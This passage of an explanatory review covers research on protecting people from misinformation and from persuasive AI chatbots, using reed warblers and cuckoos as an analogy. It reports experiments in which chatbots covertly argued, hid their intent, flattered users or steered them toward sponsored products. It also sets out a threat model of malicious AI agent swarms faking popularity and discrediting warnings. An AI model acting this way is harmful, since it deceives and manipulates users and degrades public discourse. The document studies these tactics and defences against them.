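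Some researchers aim for protection that is not tied to particular claims or topics, which *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* calls "broad-spectrum immunity". Such broad protection may be weaker. Maertens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, in which inoculation against specific content had larger effects than inoculation against techniques.

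### How quickly does protection fade?

The table shows the difference between inoculated people and a control group in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. Researchers usually consider a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Lesson | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
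| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost almost two thirds of its effect in a month and the video less than a quarter, although the video's effect was smaller to begin with. Maertens and colleagues say in their discussion that the video's effect stopped being significant within two weeks, but this does not fit their last experiment, which produced the figures above. The game's effect may also last longer than the table suggests. According to *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, an earlier study found that the benefits of a misinformation game wore off after two months, but lasted for three if people took repeated tests.

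Tests may help because they make people recall the lesson. Maertens and colleagues found that people's memory predicted their resistance better than their motivation to resist did. A booster video that re-explained emotional language raised the effect to 0.44, while one that only repeated the threat of misinformation left it at 0.26. The evidence for other boosters is weaker. Reading the text a second time seemed to help, but the difference from reading it once could be due to chance (*p* = 0.085), and a second game did not restore a significant effect.

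### What do people need to resist?

Most of this research concerns posts and articles, which, unlike chatbots, cannot reply to a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message.

AI is now also more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text for a median of 14 minutes. Some talked to an AI system and others to one of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than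 a non-political conversation did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also reduced checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

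People were poor at judging those claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. Ordinary critical reading is therefore weak protection against a fast stream of claims. Asking a chatbot for short answers might help more, but the experiment did not test whether people would ask for them.

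*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI had sizable effects on what people did as well as on what they thought. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Covert persuasion has had much less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while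 the single open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic arose naturally, so many people may have encountered few of its arguments. The result therefore does not mean that they saw through it, but it does suggest that a persuader has to give up much of its power to stay hidden. An open persuader is more powerful, but people know the conversation is taking place and can be ready for it.

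Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A chatbot can do either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and found that it could substantially raise or lower their belief. Resisting every argument from AI would protect people from the false ones, but it would also stop them learning from any that were true.

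### Warnings against chatbots

Five trials in 2026 tested warnings against AI in live conversations, and two of them involved politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that chatbots can follow instructions to persuade and may present one side of an issue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showed some people a label saying the content was AI-generated, and others the same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions.

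The other three studies were about everyday advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that promoted a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands and used three other manipulative techniques. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side.

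| Task | Warning | Influence without it | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions, United States | AI may be trying to persuade you | 8.4-point shift | about half as large |
| Policy issues, United Kingdom | "AI-generated" label | 12.6-point shift | 13.1-point shift |
| Policy issues, United Kingdom | Label, aim and instructions | 12.6-point shift | 6.3-point shift |
| Choosing a book | Warning and "Sponsored" labels | 61% chose a promoted book | 56% (not significant) |
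| Planning | Lesson beforehand | 72% compliance | 59–60% (not significant) |
| Planning | Alerts during the conversation | 72% compliance | 54% |
| A personal quarrel | AI may agree with you when you are wrong | – | no reliable change |

The British trial is the closest test so far of whether a deceiver's purpose is a better warning sign than surface features. Telling people they were talking to AI made no difference, probably because 98–99% of them realised it anyway, but telling them what the chatbot was trying to do halved its effect.

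Both political trials suggest that such warnings work across many topics. In the American trial, a general warning worked about as well as one that also disclosed which side the AI would argue for, and the effect did not vary detectably between issues or between factual and emotional appeals. In the British trial, disclosing the AI's aim had an estimated protective effect on all 60 issues. Unlike warblers, which seem to need a separate warning about each colour of cuckoo, people did not need one about each argument.

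However, these warnings came just before or during the conversation, so their effects may fade, as those of inoculation do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect people to pay less attention to such disclosures as they get used to them. Participants in their trial received an honest account of the chatbot's instructions, which a manipulator would not provide.

Warnings may help by making people argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to AI but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued less, because they saw little point in changing its mind, and it persuaded them more. In the British trial, people who knew the chatbot's aim reported arguing against it more. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another study in which AI was about equally persuasive whether people thought it was a machine or a human,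 so Tomaino's finding may not apply to every kind of conversation.

This would also explain why warnings about flattery fail, since people who are told they were right have little reason to object. Ibrahim and colleagues told participants exactly what the chatbot might do. The warning lowered their trust in it and made it seem less objective, but they remained about as convinced that they were in the right and about as unwilling to make amends. Unfamiliarity with the tactic does not explain this result, which is more like a warbler recognising a cuckoo but still letting her lay.

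Elsewhere, too, people's distrust of AI did not always match their resistance to it. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. In the planning trial, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages, yet the alerts reduced how often they followed the chatbot's steering.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested only 30 people in each group, so their trial does not establish that alerts work better than lessons. A separate AI system issued the alerts, and in the group that could dismiss them, about a third were false alarms, raised at messages where the script contained no manipulation. The alerts were less effective when people had to write a response before continuing, although that difference could also be due to chance.

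### Do warnings make people reject true information?

The evidence on posts and articles is fairly reassuring. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. But they also cite five studies in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the technique but not tell true from false, unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Emotional language is an imperfect guide to truth, since a true report about a disaster may use it and a false one may sound calm.

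The evidence on chatbots is thinner. Orchinik and Rand found that trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 after a warning, which was not statistically significant. They measured people's general attitude, not whether people still accept a true claim when AI makes it. A warning that halves the influence of every persuasive chatbot would also halve the benefit of one that talks people out of conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand did not test for this effect and recommend that future studies do.

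The size of each kind of error also depends on the setting. Most people who ask a chatbot about medicine doses or tax forms are using a system that isn't trying to manipulate them, so general suspicion there would produce mostly false alarms. But everyone who uses a campaign's chatbot faces an attempt to persuade them. The British disclosure was useful partly because it appeared only where there was something to disclose.

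### How far does the comparison with cuckoos hold?

A female cuckoo keeps one adult plumage, and a population's colours change only over generations. A chatbot can change its tone and arguments within minutes and present itself differently to each person. If no two people meet the same form, then in the earlier warning model a warning can protect others only if they generalise from it. This makes AI harder to guard against than a cuckoo for anyone who learns to recognise only specific forms.

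So far, though, AI's persuasiveness does not seem to come from variety. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in which packing replies with facts increased persuasion, while tailoring them to a person's attitudes and background did little. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite other work in which personalisation did help, so the question is not settled. If the main method is the same for everyone, one warning about it could protect many people, even if their conversations look different.

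The trials also made it easier for warnings to work, because the persuader could not respond to them. In the British trial, the chatbot was not told which disclosure each person had seen, so it could no more adjust to a warning than a dummy cuckoo can change its approach when a warbler recognises it. A real campaign could try different replies on people who had been warned and keep whichever worked best. Persuasion was therefore halved when the persuader did not adapt, and the reduction could be smaller when it does.

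Cuckoos and AI also differ in how often their targets raise the alarm. A warbler can learn from its neighbours only if one of them recognises a cuckoo and mobs it. In the book experiment, only 22% of people reported any bias when the chatbot actively promoted certain books, and only 15% did when Salvi and colleagues told it to hide its intent. Hiding its intent also reduced the share of people who chose a promoted book from 61% to 41%, but that was still twice the share expected by chance.

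A warning can spread even when each person is unlikely to detect a tactic, but people's willingness to speak up may matter as much as their ability to notice. Suppose someone has 20 friends who have all used a chatbot with hidden intent. If each has a 15% chance of noticing, there is a 96% chance that at least one does. But if only one in ten of those who notice mentions it, the chance that the person hears a warning is about 26%. These figures assume that friends notice independently and have all met the same tactic.

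Warblers learn little from being parasitised, and their warnings come instead from pairs that catch a cuckoo near the nest. People who notice an attempt at manipulation could likewise warn others, even if most victims never find out. Unlike parasitised warblers, human victims can also learn later. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books the chatbot had promoted, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points.

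One person warning another is the step that most resembles the warblers' learning. These chatbot trials measured only the people whom researchers had warned, so they cannot show whether protection spreads. Costello and colleagues found that participants wrote much more accurate mock social media posts after AI had argued against a conspiracy theory, while AI that argued for one had little effect on what they wrote. Accurate beliefs may therefore spread more readily than false ones, at least in this setting. But nobody read the posts, and correcting a belief is different from teaching someone to recognise a tactic.

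People have an advantage over warblers because they can explain a warning, whereas a warbler that watches a mobbing sees what its neighbours attack but not why. Someone who learns that a chatbot may be selecting evidence for one side can apply that warning to housing policy, family values or a product they have never heard of. People can also look up a claim, ask someone who disagrees, or wait a day before acting. Waiting could help because persuasion fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36–42% of the effect remained after a month. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

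The fading of persuasion's effects protects people less when the persuader controls the timing. A campaign can hold its conversations in the last week before a vote, while a lesson given at school or in the spring may have lost most of its effect by then. Defenders would have to time booster lessons to the campaign, and they may not know when it will start.

Institutions can also protect people who do not recognise an AI tactic, a form of protection that warblers lack. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that this requirement alone will do little against political persuasion. They argue that rules should also make operators disclose a chatbot's purpose, in a form that others can audit. People in their trial who learned the chatbot's purpose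 also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, so a warning can increase demand for rules as well as make individuals more cautious.

Developers can also limit the AI itself. Costello and colleagues found that instructing AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. These limits require no effort from the listener, but they depend on the people who build and run the system, and someone who wants to deceive can look for a model without them.

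### Is human vigilance robust enough?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than many suppose. Costello and colleagues argue similarly that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which may help explain why mass persuasion is so difficult. On this view, AI changes minds mainly by supplying relevant evidence, and people would resist it if it offered nothing worthwhile.

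Evidence from outside short experiments gives this view some support. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that strong effects in studies have not been followed by evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the price of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is not large enough to transform campaigning. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues is stronger evidence, because its participants were already using the chatbot and it barely changed their views.

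These findings show that large-scale persuasion is difficult, but they don't necessarily show that people are vigilant. Someone may ignore a campaign because they are busy, without judging its arguments. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who did pay attention could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they yield mainly to good evidence. A lack of visible cases is also weak evidence about covert campaigns, since few people would notice a successful one.

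Schroeder and colleagues, whom Orchinik and Rand cite, are more pessimistic in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025). A swarm is a large number of AI agents working together. It could keep testing new approaches and drop those that people had learned to recognise, much as a phishing campaign could keep its most successful story. It could also make a view look popular by having hundreds of accounts express it, so it would not need to win each argument.

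A swarm could also undermine shared warnings directly, which cuckoos cannot do. Reed warblers learn from other warblers with nests to defend, but people on a social network could be learning from AI accounts posing as other people. These accounts could claim that a genuine warning was a hoax, or raise so many false alarms that people stopped listening. People would then need to know who was warning them as well as what the warning said, so they would have more reason to trust friends, colleagues and established institutions than strangers online.

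In all the trials described here, one person talked with one AI system, so we cannot tell from them how well people would resist a swarm of AI accounts. Eight weeks of covert argument had only a small effect, which is some reason to doubt that hidden persuasion is powerful. But that effect came from a single chatbot that argued only when the topic came up, and many accounts that raise the topic themselves would be much harder to resist.

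A human version of the two-colour experiment would start with groups of friends or colleagues. Researchers would warn a few members of each group about one tactic, give them a few weeks to talk to the others, and then have an AI system try either that tactic or a new one on the members the researchers had not warned. In some groups, the AI could change its approach whenever it met resistance. If the members the researchers had not warned resisted both tactics, even when the AI adapted, people's shared warnings would have protected them against an unfamiliar threat, which the reed warblers' warnings did not do.
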